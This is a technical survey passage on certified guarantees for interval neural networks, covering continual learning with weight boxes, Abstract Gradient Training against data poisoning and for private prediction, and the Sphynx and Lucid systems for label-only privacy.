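It is too hard to search over regions of every shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict T to a simpler family. They mention boxes and zonotopes, which are boxes that a linear map may have stretched or tilted, and work out the method for boxes. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of all the intervals, the problem is to

maximise size(l, u) subject to (1/N) · Σ φ̄(l, u, xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ c,

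where the sum runs over N examples and φ̄ is the upper bound on φ that interval propagation gives for the whole box. Because this bound can be too high, the search may settle for a smaller box than necessary, but a box that meets the constraint is safe on these examples.

The algorithm combines both aims in one expression,

size(l, u) + λ · (c − average of φ̄),

and alternates between two steps. One adjusts the box to increase this expression. The other raises λ if the box violates the limit and lowers it if there is room to spare. (The update rules in the paper have both signs reversed.) Accuracy has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A final check then computes a certificate for the accuracy itself.

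Averaging also loosens the bound, because φ̄ is computed using the worst network for each example separately. Suppose a classifier computes x + b, with b between −1.5 and 1.5, and should give a positive result for x = 1 and a negative one for x = −1. Some values of b misclassify the first example and others misclassify the second, but no value misclassifies both, so the true lowest accuracy is 50%, while the certified accuracy is 0%.

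The guarantee also has to extend from N examples to the distribution they come from. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of

√( ln(1/β) / (2N) ),

where β is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 examples and β = 0.01, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% requires a certified accuracy of 94.8% on the sample. One margin is enough for all the networks in the box, because φ̄ already covers the worst of them. But the examples must not have influenced the choice of box. The paper's text calls for a held-out set, while its pseudocode passes the same data to the training and to the search.

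### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

A network that learns a series of tasks often gets much worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already used weight boxes to counter this. Its method, InterContiNet, starts from a wide box after each task and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. Each new box must lie inside the previous one.

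In one run on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With a fraction of 95%, later training could not lower its accuracy on that task's training data below 0.95 · 95.3% ≈ 90.5%. A fraction of 5% guaranteed almost nothing, but the accuracy still stayed above 90%. InterContiNet's results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When the network was given each picture's task, it averaged 72.6%, compared with 93.0% for Learning without Forgetting, which trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs.

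Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method with InterContiNet, Learning without Forgetting, plain training, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights. They split the MNIST handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. When the network was given the identity of the task, all the continual-learning methods kept it accurate on the old digits. In the harder versions, accuracy fell for every method as tasks were added. The new method's accuracy was competitive with that of the baselines, and its guarantees were less prone to collapse than InterContiNet's. The paper gives the certified accuracies only in plots.

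On CIFAR-10, they trained an 18-layer network (ResNet18) on the first task and then updated only the classifier at its end. The results were similar, but when the task stayed the same and the kinds of picture changed, the certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy the baselines actually achieved.

Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for finding the box. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 for finding its box, and plain training took 16 seconds.

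The fine-tuning experiments used text representations from large language models. For each model, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained one linear layer to recognise hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset, certified a box for that layer, and then updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. The update sometimes reduced accuracy on the new data slightly, while the guaranteed accuracy on Jigsaw was often substantial. In a similar test on sentiment in several languages, some of the results matched or beat EWC. The language models themselves stayed frozen, so these experiments do not show that one can certify fine-tuning of a whole language model.

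### Keeping a moving agent out of holes

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same kind of box to reinforcement learning, where a network chooses actions and learns from rewards. In one test, an agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into holes and then has to learn a second map with the holes in other places. In another, an agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones.

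The specification lists the positions where some action is unsafe, with the safe actions for each. The agent always takes the action with the highest probability. If m actions are safe and their probabilities add up to more than m/(m + 1), the most likely action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(m + 1) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. This sum has a gradient, so the search can use it directly.

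The table shows averages over ten runs. "Safe positions" is the share of the listed positions on the old map where the agent still chooses a safe action after learning the new map.

| Test | Method | Safe positions | Reward, old map | Reward, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Before the update | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen lake | Unconstrained | 88% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake | EWC | 94% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
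| Frozen lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Apples | Before the update | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Apples | Unconstrained | 93% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Apples | EWC | 93% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Apples | SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Only SafeAdapt guarantees the 100%, and it learned the new maps as well as unconstrained training did. But in the apple test, the reward on the old map fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The certificate only covers avoiding poisoned apples, so the agent can satisfy it while collecting fewer good ones. The method also needs a complete list of the dangerous positions, which is feasible on a small grid but not for a car on a road.

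### Good updates outside the box

A box can exclude updates that meet the specification. Suppose the speed predictor also has a bias, so it computes w · x + b, starting from w = 1 and b = 0. With w = 0.5 and b = 10, its predictions run from 15 to 20, well within the limits. But any box that contains both networks also contains w = 0.5 with b = 0, which violates the specification by predicting a speed of 5 when the current speed is 10, so no certified box can contain both. A tilted region could contain both, because every network on the straight line between them meets the specification.

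The largest box is also not always the most useful. The certified box with the largest area for this predictor has w in [0.8, 1.025] and b in [0, 4.5], so the bias cannot go below 0. An update to w = 1.1 and b = −1 would be safe, but clipping changes it to w = 1.025 and b = 0. A smaller certified box, with w in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [−1, 3], would have allowed the original update.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale. In one search, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that let the network learn a second task best had appeared early. They think the later steps mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output. Their program therefore saves several boxes during the search and clips the proposed update to whichever box is closest to it or gives the best result on the new data.

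Clipping can nearly stop the network from learning a new task. In the version of the MNIST test where the network must tell all the digits apart without being told the task, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box. Accuracy rose to 73% when the search used a little data from the second task to decide which weights most needed room to change, and froze 82.5% of the weights. This doesn't weaken the guarantee for the first task, but it requires knowing something about the next task in advance.

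This is harder in deep networks, because intervals in the early layers widen the computed output range most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore expect the search to leave the early layers almost frozen, so that only the last layers can still learn.

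## Enclosing every network that altered training data could produce

So far, we have obtained each box by setting δ or by searching for a large box that met a specification. We can also compute the box from the training process, which is useful when part of the training data is in doubt. An attacker may have altered some examples (data poisoning), or people may ask a company to delete theirs. The company then wants a guarantee for every network that training could have produced from any permitted version of the data.

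Retraining on every altered version of the training data is rarely possible. With 3,000 training examples, there are about 1.6 · 10²⁸ ways to flip ten labels, and an attacker who can rewrite examples freely has infinitely many options. The method in *Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT) trains only once. For each parameter, it tracks the ordinary value and an interval that contains the parameter's value in every training run on altered data.

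### Carrying a box through training

Networks normally learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of b examples and computes a gradient for each, which measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. It averages these gradients into Δ and moves the parameters the other way:

θ ← θ − α · Δ,

where α is the learning rate.

AGT assumes that every altered run starts from the same parameters, sees the examples in the same order, and uses the same settings. The first box therefore has zero width. For each batch, interval propagation gives the range of the network's outputs over the current box. The same arithmetic, run backwards through the layers, gives a range for each example's gradient. The derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative totals and 1 for positive ones, so a neuron whose total could have either sign gets the interval [0, 1]. AGT combines these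 ranges into bounds Δ_L and Δ_U on the average gradient and updates the box:

θ_L ← θ_L − α · Δ_U

θ_U ← θ_U − α · Δ_L.

The bounds swap places because the update subtracts the gradient.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, prove by induction that the box contains the parameters of every altered run after every step. Before the first step, it contains the only possible starting point. If it contains the parameters of every altered run after some number of steps, then each run computes its next gradient at a point in the box, on a permitted version of the batch, so its average gradient lies between Δ_L and Δ_U. Its new parameters are therefore at least θ_L − α · Δ_U and at most θ_U − α · Δ_L, which are the bounds of the new box.

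The final box is an interval neural network whose intervals can differ in width. The company can test the network's predictions with the methods from earlier sections. The guarantee covers only one random seed, so it does not extend to a network trained from another starting point.

### What altered examples can do in one step

The bounds on the average gradient depend on the kind of alteration. Suppose a batch has four examples whose gradients for some parameter are 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.6, with an average of 0. If one example may be missing, the average could be as high as 0.2 (without the −0.6) or as low as about −0.17 (without the 0.5).

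If an attacker may replace an example with anything, the new gradient could be arbitrarily large, and no finite interval would be sure to contain it. AGT therefore clips every gradient entry to the range [−κ, κ], which changes the training algorithm slightly. With κ = 1, replacing the −0.6 with 1 gives the highest average, 0.4, and replacing the 0.5 with −1 gives the lowest, −0.375. If the attacker can only change examples within limits, AGT computes how much each example's gradient could change and adds up the n largest changes.

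AGT does this separately for each parameter. The training example to replace to raise one parameter the most may differ from the one for another parameter, so usually no single attack reaches a corner of the box.

With a batch of 100, a learning rate of 0.1, and gradients clipped to [−1, 1], replacing one example can change that example's gradient by at most 2. In one step, this changes the batch's average gradient by at most 0.02 and the parameter by at most 0.002 in either direction. Over 100 steps, these changes add up to at most 0.2.

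AGT allows n alterations in every batch because it doesn't track which batches the attacker has already altered. If the 100 steps are a single pass through 10,000 examples and the attacker has replaced only one, the direct effect is at most 0.002, but AGT still allows for 0.2.

### Why the intervals keep widening

Once the parameters are uncertain, the gradients of the unaltered examples are uncertain too. This widens the box further at the next step, which the 0.2 does not include.

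Suppose a model predicts w · x, and all 100 examples have x = 1 and a correct answer of 0. With squared error, each gradient is 2w. Training starts at w = 0, and the attacker replaces one example in every batch with one whose gradient is −1. A real run then computes

w ← w − 0.1 · (99 · 2w − 1)/100 = 0.802w + 0.001.

The 99 unaltered examples pull w back towards 0, so it never exceeds about 0.005. If AGT's interval is [−r, r], its upper end instead follows

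r ← r + 0.1 · (99 · 2r + 1)/100 = 1.198r + 0.001.

| Steps | Direct effects alone | Largest w in a real run | Upper end of AGT's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0045 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.0050 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0051 | 7.9 |

(The direct effect is 0.001 per step instead of 0.002 because the replaced gradient moves from 0 to −1, not from 1 to −1.)

AGT combines the highest w with the lowest gradient, but the lowest gradient occurs at the lowest w. The dependency loss of interval arithmetic therefore recurs at every training step, and the ends of the interval move away from 0 even though training moves w towards it. Clipping eventually stops the interval from growing exponentially, since no step can move either end by more than 0.1, but by then the interval is too wide to be useful.

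AGT therefore works best with large batches and few steps. A larger batch dilutes the effect of the altered examples, and fewer steps limit the feedback. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Classification with more than two classes is also harder, because the usual loss function has especially loose interval bounds.

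### Linear bounds when a weight's sign is unknown

Tighter bounds on the network's output slow the growth. AGT can get them from CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's total z lies in [−1, 2], its output is at most (2/3) · (z + 1) and at least z. CROWN bounds the network's output from above by working backwards from the last layer, using the upper line for a neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for one with a negative weight. The resulting upper bound is a linear function of the network's input.

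With interval weights, the coefficients of these linear functions also become intervals. If a neuron's weight interval contains zero, as [−0.1, 0.2] does, the neuron might raise or lower the output, so it isn't clear which line to use. Sosnin and colleagues then replace both lines with constants. The neuron's output is between 0 and 2, so its contribution is between −0.2 and 0.4 whatever z is. This is sound, but it discards the neuron's dependence on earlier layers. (Taken literally, their printed formulas multiply the constant by zero, which removes the contribution.) As training widens the box, more intervals contain zero.

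This loss looks avoidable for ReLU networks. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the contribution is at most 0.2 times the output for every weight in the interval. Since 0.2 is positive, the upper line applies and gives the bound 0.2 · (2/3) · (z + 1), which reaches 0.4 only at z = 2. The integer programs in earlier sections eliminate weights in the same way.

CROWN is not always tighter than interval propagation. It multiplies the interval matrices from the last layer to the first, while propagation goes from first to last, and the order of multiplication affects the width of the resulting intervals. In tests on household electricity data, CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals for deeper networks, while propagation sometimes gave narrower ones for shallow, wide networks. AGT computes both and keeps the tighter bound for each quantity. For the backward pass it uses only interval propagation,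 because straight lines fit the gradient of the loss badly.

With propagation, AGT usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training. For a network with m layers of n neurons, CROWN's computation per example grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for propagation.

### Checking the box against every possible label flip

On a small enough dataset, one can retrain on every altered version and see how loose the box is. *Abstract Gradient Training* does this with 128 points in two half-moon-shaped classes, a ten-parameter model, and 14 training steps. The attacker may flip one label, so there are only 128 altered datasets.

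The paper also formulates training as an optimisation problem whose variables are the parameters after each step, the gradients and the attacker's choices. Because the weights are now variables too, the program is no longer linear. The table gives the sum of the widths of the ten final intervals.

| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Linear relaxation, all 14 steps together | 207.7 | 157 s |
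| Exact program, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Exact program, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 min |

The intervals in the last row are exact, meaning that for each endpoint, some label flip produces a network that reaches it. Interval propagation gives intervals 22 times too wide. Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the excess width, because the program still passes only a box to the next step. The rest disappears only when one program covers all the steps, so the dependence between steps matters more here than the precision within each step.

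For a single flip, retraining 128 times is clearly the better method, since each run trains only ten parameters for 14 steps. But covering every way to flip two labels would take 8,128 runs, and covering every way to flip five would take about 265 million. AGT takes roughly the same amount of computation for any number of flips.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode all of training and the final test as one mixed-integer program. Solving it finds the worst attack and proves that none does more damage. On 100 half-moon points with a linear model, the solver finished within an hour only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. Exhaustive retraining, which they use to help the solver, could give an exact answer only for about four flips or fewer. In all their experiments, which used 80 to 320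 training examples, the earlier incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy. AGT is therefore least useful on small datasets, where one altered example is a large share of each batch.

### Poisoning experiments

Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that every network in the box classifies correctly. The larger experiments in *Abstract Gradient Training* all use interval bounds, since exact programs would take too long.

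| Task | Examples in dataset | Part trained with AGT | Batch size | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | one hidden layer, usually 50 neurons | usually 10,000 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | linear model on 32 features | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | 97,477 | dense layer of a small image network | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering angles | 31,573 | last layers of a driving network | 10,000 | 2 |

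On MNIST, each batch is the whole dataset, so training takes only three steps. Keeping the early layers of the image networks fixed avoids much of the growth, but it assumes that the data used to train those layers are clean.

On the electricity data, AGT gave useful bounds on the prediction error even when an attacker could slightly change all 10,000 examples in every batch. The bounds became looser with wider and deeper networks, smaller batches and higher learning rates.

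The retinal network first learned to separate normal from abnormal scans without any cases of drusen, deposits under the retina. It then learned from batches containing 3,000 drusen scans, any of which might be poisoned. With about 600 flipped labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before it saw any drusen. Beyond that point, the certificate cannot show that the extra training helped. Small changes to the images had a slightly larger effect, since allowing changes of just over 0.02 per pixel in about 500 scans pushed the certified accuracy below that earlier level. On half-moon data, by contrast, flipping only five labels widened the bounds about as much as slightly moving 200 points.

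For the digits, the paper compares AGT with two existing defences against flipped labels. Randomized smoothing, which applies only to linear models here, did worse than AGT when few labels were flipped and better when more were. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) splits the data into many parts, trains a network on each and takes a vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so altering it can change only one vote. DPA gave stronger guarantees than AGT in every case, but it used 3,000 networks and took about 20 hours, while AGT took a few seconds. AGT also applies to an ordinary single network, which is useful to anyone who needs to analyse that network rather than replace it with an ensemble.

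Sosnin and colleagues also ran real attacks. On the electricity data, the attacks moved the parameters only a little, leaving them well inside the boxes. A better attack might have moved them further, so this result alone doesn't show how loose the boxes were.

### Deleted examples and private predictions

AGT can also certify that retraining without n examples would not change a prediction, provided that every network in the box for n missing examples predicts the same class. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests that a company could keep the network online until it has received n deletion requests. Of the four kinds of change tested on 3,000 half-moon points, deletion gave the tightest bounds, because it adds no new gradients. But the certificate covers only the predicted class. The stored parameters still depend on the deleted examples, and a user who sees the exact probabilities might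 notice a difference.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person in the data. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. One way to achieve this is to add random noise to each prediction. If a classifier outputs 0 or 1, replacing one example could change the output by 1, so the standard method adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε and then compares the result with 0.5.

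Most predictions are more stable than this. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, use AGT to find how many replaced examples a prediction can withstand. If it is certified for n replacements, they can use Cauchy noise with a scale of

6 · e^(−βn)/ε, where β is at most ε/6.

With ε = 2 and n = 15, the scale is about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the Laplace noise. The chance that the noise reverses the prediction falls from 18% to 1.3%. Near the decision boundary, where n is 0, the method has no advantage.

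They tested this on synthetic clusters, retinal scans and 40,000 film reviews that the language model GPT-2 had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. For the reviews, they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons in three full-batch steps. Accuracy stayed close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than was possible with the standard noise. The improvement was largest for the well-separated clusters and the film reviews. AGT has to compute a separate box for each n, so the clusters, with n from 1 to 100, needed 100 boxes.

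*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to numerical predictions and to releasing the parameters themselves. Noise is added to the parameters according to the width of the parameters' intervals, which makes them safe to publish. Training can then continue from the noisy parameters with the intervals reset to zero width, but every release uses some of the privacy budget. For small ε, the method beat the standard private training algorithm, DP-SGD, on MNIST and film reviews when both used the same batch size and learning rate.

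The approach becomes harder with more parameters, because β can be at most ε/(6p) for a model with p parameters. For the diabetes classifier with 1,377 parameters and ε = 1, the factor e^(−βn) halves only after about 5,700 replacements. The noise therefore has to cover almost the full width of the box for thousands of replaced examples, or for the entire dataset if it has fewer examples than that.

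## Enclosing the networks trained without one person's data

When only one person's data may be missing, the set of possible networks is finite: one for each person left out, plus the one trained on everybody. A company could train them all and use the lowest and highest values of each weight as the ends of that weight's interval, without bounding any training step. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023) try to get nearly the same intervals by training only a small share of the networks.

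The aim is to protect people against attackers who can query a classifier and see only the label it returns. In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses these labels to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If the classifier would have returned the same label without that person's data, the label gives the attacker no evidence about whether the data were included.

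A network has local differential classification privacy (LDCP) for a set of inputs and a label y if it and every network trained without one person's entry assign y to every input in the set. The set can be a single input, all inputs that differ from it by at most 0.05 in each feature, or all inputs that differ from it only in a sensitive feature such as sex or age.

Unlike differential privacy, LDCP doesn't require random noise, so it can hold for an ordinary network. It is also narrower, because it covers only the label on the chosen inputs, not the exact scores, and only one missing person at a time. All the networks start from the same random seed, so the missing entry is the only deliberate difference between them.

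Checking LDCP directly takes a lot of computation. For the Adult census data, it requires training and verifying 32,562 networks. Even though these networks had two hidden layers of only 50 neurons, training them took 45 hours on one GPU, and verifying them one by one took another 2.7 hours for each set of inputs.

### Why the observed range is too narrow

Reshef and colleagues use the term "hyper-network" for an interval neural network that contains a given set of networks. The obvious way to estimate one is to train a random sample of the networks and take the range of each weight across the sample.

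Suppose the sample has 100 networks. A weight in a new network is outside the observed range only if it is the lowest or the highest of the 101 values. Each of the 101 is equally likely to be the lowest, and the same goes for the highest, so the new weight is inside with probability 99/101, or about 98%. But the new network is in the box only if all its weights are inside. For 100 independent weights, the probability of that is

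(99/101)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135.

A larger sample raises this probability, but with 10,000 independent weights, reaching 90% would take about 190,000 networks, and the Adult data allows only 32,562.

Real weights are not independent. Reshef and colleagues trained 2,024 networks for the Adult network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. If the weights were independent, about 0.005% of new networks would fall inside the observed ranges, counting only the 10,000 weights between the hidden layers, but the measured share was 55%. Presumably, leaving out an unusual person gives many weights extreme values at once, which concentrates the misses in fewer networks. A box that misses almost half the networks is still of little use for a privacy guarantee.

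### Predicting the interval

The intervals must therefore extend beyond the observed values. Reshef and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each parameter's observed values and use it to estimate how far the unobserved values might extend. Their system, Sphynx, does this in four steps.

Sphynx first normalises the values. It subtracts the median from each one and divides by the average distance from the median, so that parameters of different sizes become comparable.

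The second step makes the distribution more regular, using the Yeo–Johnson transformation. For a normalised value z, it computes

T(z) = ((1 + z)^λ − 1) / λ for z ≥ 0

T(z) = −((1 − z)^(2−λ) − 1) / (2 − λ) for z < 0,

with logarithms replacing the formulas where a denominator would be zero. Sphynx chooses the λ that fits the data best. At λ = 1 the values stay as they are, while a smaller λ pulls in a long tail of high values. Sphynx keeps λ between 0 and 2 because other values would put a ceiling or a floor on the transformed values. At λ = −1, for example, T(z) never reaches 1, so a predicted upper end of 2 would not correspond to any weight.

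Next comes kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each observed value and averages the bumps. Sphynx uses the Laplace distribution for the bumps, whose tails fall off more slowly than a normal distribution's. With K transformed values y₁, …, y_K and a bump width h, the upper end of the interval is

h · ln( (e^(y₁/h) + … + e^(y_K/h)) / K ) + h · ln(1/α′),

where α′ is the accepted chance that a new value falls outside. The lower end has the same form with the signs reversed. The width h is the average distance of the transformed values from their median.

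Finally, Sphynx reverses the transformation and the normalisation to get an interval for the original parameter.

To contain a whole network with probability 1 − α, Sphynx sets α′ to α divided by the number of parameters. The chance that at least one parameter is outside its interval is then at most α, by the union bound. In the experiments α was 0.1, so a network with 10,000 parameters needs α′ = 0.00001.

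Suppose five networks have the values 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for some weight. The median is 0.50 and the average distance from it is 0.012, so the normalised values are −1.67, −0.83, 0, 0.83 and 1.67. These are symmetric, so we can take λ = 1, which gives h = 1. The upper end is 0.61 + ln(100,000) ≈ 12.1. On the original scale, this is 0.50 + 12.1 · 0.012 ≈ 0.65, and the interval is [0.35, 0.65], about seven times as wide as the observed range. Most of the extra width comes from having to cover 10,000 parameters at once. If the network had only this one parameter, α′ would be 0.1 and the interval would be [0.47, 0.53].

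Sphynx trains 400 networks at a time and predicts the intervals again after each round. It stops when, for at least 90% of the intervals, the overlap between the old and new versions is at least 90% of the range they cover together.

The method's theorem assumes that the fitted distribution is correct, including its tails. A sample of about 2,000 networks can't confirm this, because it contains almost no information about events that happen once in 100,000 cases. The tail estimates therefore depend on the shape of the Laplace bumps. The stopping rule doesn't test that shape either, since the intervals can stabilize at the wrong width.

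### How many networks the intervals contained

Reshef and colleagues also trained all the networks, so they could count how many fell inside the predicted intervals. The table compares these intervals with plain ranges from the same samples. The last column compares the predicted intervals with the exact ranges over all the networks, as a geometric average.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Inside plain ranges | Inside predicted intervals | Width compared with exact ranges |
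|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 × 50 | 77% | 95% | 4.5 |
| Adult | 2 × 100 | 55% | 93% | 2.8 |
| Adult | 4 × 50 | 58% | 92% | 2.8 |
| Bank marketing | 2 × 50 | 80% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Bank marketing | 2 × 100 | 73% | 90% | 3.2 |
| Bank marketing | 4 × 50 | 75% | 90% | 1.9 |
| Credit card default | 2 × 50 | 84% | 96% | 15.1 |
| Credit card default | 2 × 100 | 67% | 91% | 3.7 |
| Credit card default | 4 × 50 | 73% | 93% | 3.5 |

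The predicted intervals reached the 90% target in every case, which supports the method better than its theorem does. They are usually two to five times as wide as necessary.

All the steps contribute. For the Adult network with two layers of 100 neurons, 71% of the predicted intervals contained their weight's value in all 32,562 networks, compared with 20% of the plain ranges. Fitting a normal distribution instead of Laplace bumps reduced the share to 48%. Without normalisation, the share was 23%, even though the intervals were on average about 300,000 times too wide.

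### Whose privacy the certificate covers

LDCP is a property of all the networks, but the 90% applies to one unseen network at a time. In the first row of the table, about 5% of the networks are outside the box, so a proof about the box does not cover the roughly 1,800 people they correspond to.

A network falls outside the enclosure when leaving out one person's data moved some weight unusually far. The people left out of these networks are therefore the ones on whom the original network depends most, at least as measured by its weights. Leaving out their data may still change no labels, but a privacy guarantee would matter most for them.

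Sphynx tests the whole box, but it is uncertain which of the real networks are inside. The sampling method of Marzari and colleagues has a different kind of uncertainty, because it tests only some of the networks in a known box. The boxes that Abstract Gradient Training computes from the training process are guaranteed to contain all the real networks, provided that its assumptions about training hold.

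### Verifying the hyper-network

Once it has the intervals, Sphynx checks the hyper-network with the same kind of MILP as in earlier sections. The MILP requires non-negative inputs, so Reshef and colleagues scale the features to between 0 and 1. They represent each category of a feature such as occupation by the coordinates of a point on a quarter circle where neither coordinate is negative.

For inputs that may be negative, they widen the MILP's bounds on each neuron's total. If an input can be as low as −1 and its weight has the interval [0.4, 0.6], each bound moves outwards by (0.6 − 0.4) · 1 = 0.2. In the earlier example with inputs of 2 and −1, this widens the incorrect range from the unmodified constraints, [1.3, 1.7], to the correct one, [1.1, 1.9]. The correction is always sound, but it is too large when the input is above its lower limit.

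They also tried faster methods, including interval propagation, but the bounds were too loose to prove much.

For each dataset and network, Sphynx was tested on 100 inputs with each of the three kinds of input set, and its answers were compared with those from checking every network separately. Sphynx was right in 93.3% of cases. In 5.5%, the property held but Sphynx could not prove it, because the box also contains networks that leaving out one person would not produce. In 1.1%, Sphynx certified the property even though a network outside the box violated it. This share reached 9% in the worst combination of dataset, network and kind of input set.

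Up to 10% of the networks were outside the box, yet very few certificates were false, which suggests that most of those networks still gave the same labels. This is plausible because a network is outside the box if even one of its weights is slightly outside its interval.

### How much time it saved

Sphynx trains only 7% of the networks, according to the paper, though the share ranged from 4.5% to 13%. Training became 13.6 times faster on average. Verification became about 17,000 times faster because one program replaces tens of thousands.

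Reshef and colleagues summarise this as reducing total execution time by four orders of magnitude, but the reduction depends on the number of input sets checked. For the smallest Adult network, Sphynx cut training from 44.6 hours to 3.3 hours and checking one set from 2.73 hours to 0.35 seconds. The whole process is therefore about 14 times faster for one set and about 95 times faster for 100 sets. It would be 10,000 times faster for about 19,000 sets.

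If the set is a single input, the direct method doesn't need a verifier. Once all the networks are trained, one can run the input through each and compare the labels.

### Training every network after all

*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents Lucid, a later system by two of the same researchers. In Lucid, the company gives up the earlier saving in training and trains every network, so the intervals are exact ranges and certainly contain all the networks.

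Lucid also covers all possible inputs instead of one set at a time. It measures the network's confidence in a label by how far that label's score exceeds the next highest. For each label, it computes an upper bound on the full network's confidence over inputs that some network trained without one person's data classifies differently. If the confidence for a new input is above this bound, leaving out any one person's data would not change the label, so Lucid returns it unaltered.

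Otherwise, Lucid chooses the label at random, with the network's own label e^(ε/2) times as likely as each alternative. With two labels, it returns the network's own label 62% of the time when ε = 1 and half the time when ε = 0. The result is individual differential privacy, which protects the people in the given dataset but, unlike ordinary differential privacy, guarantees nothing for other datasets.

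To find the bound, Lucid solves a MILP that contains the full network and a hyper-network, with the same input going into both. One hyper-network for all the left-out networks gives a poor bound, because even exact ranges allow many combinations of weights that no training run produced. Lucid therefore divides the networks into groups with similar parameters and builds a hyper-network for each. It keeps dividing the group with the highest bound until that group is a single network, which has no excess width.

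In the paper's example with four networks, the first hyper-network gives an upper bound of 0.55. Dividing the networks gives 0.21 for a group of three and 0.52 for the fourth alone. None of the three can exceed 0.21, so the answer is 0.52, and Lucid doesn't have to examine those three separately.

Two more techniques shorten the search. The full network and the networks trained without one person's data are so similar that each neuron's value can differ only slightly between them, and Lucid adds limits on these differences as constraints. Where the limits are very tight, Lucid also drops the neuron's binary variable, which loosens the bound slightly. The table shows the effect on a network that detects spam accounts on Twitter. The bounds and times are for one of the network's two labels, and the accuracy is for ε = 0.

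| Method | Bound on confidence | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hyper-network | 1.62 | 8 h (time limit) | 85.4% |
| With limits on the differences | 1.22 | 0.18 h | 87.5% |
| With limits and groups | 0.46 | 4.56 h | 89.3% |
| Lucid (also drops some binary variables) | 0.51 | 1.16 h | 89.3% |

Without any protection, the accuracy was 89.7%. The first bound is loose partly because the solver ran out of time. The second is still 2.7 times the third, mainly because all the networks are enclosed in one box. Checking the networks trained without one person's data one at a time covered fewer than 5% of them in eight hours.

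Across eleven networks and four datasets, Lucid's protection reduced accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points at ε = 0 and 1.1 points at ε = 1. At ε = 1, DP-SGD reduced it by 14.3 points and ALIBI, which protects only the classifier's output, by 2.7, but both provide the stronger, ordinary form of differential privacy. On one Adult network, Lucid raised accuracy from 79.2% to 80.1%. The network must have been wrong more than half the time on the inputs where Lucid replaced its answer with a coin toss.

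The analysis took 4.8 hours per network on average, apparently not counting the time to train all the others. A company that has trained them all could instead run each query through every one and randomise the label only when they disagree. That would lower accuracy by just 0.12 points at ε = 0, but answering a query took 25 seconds on average, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for Lucid.
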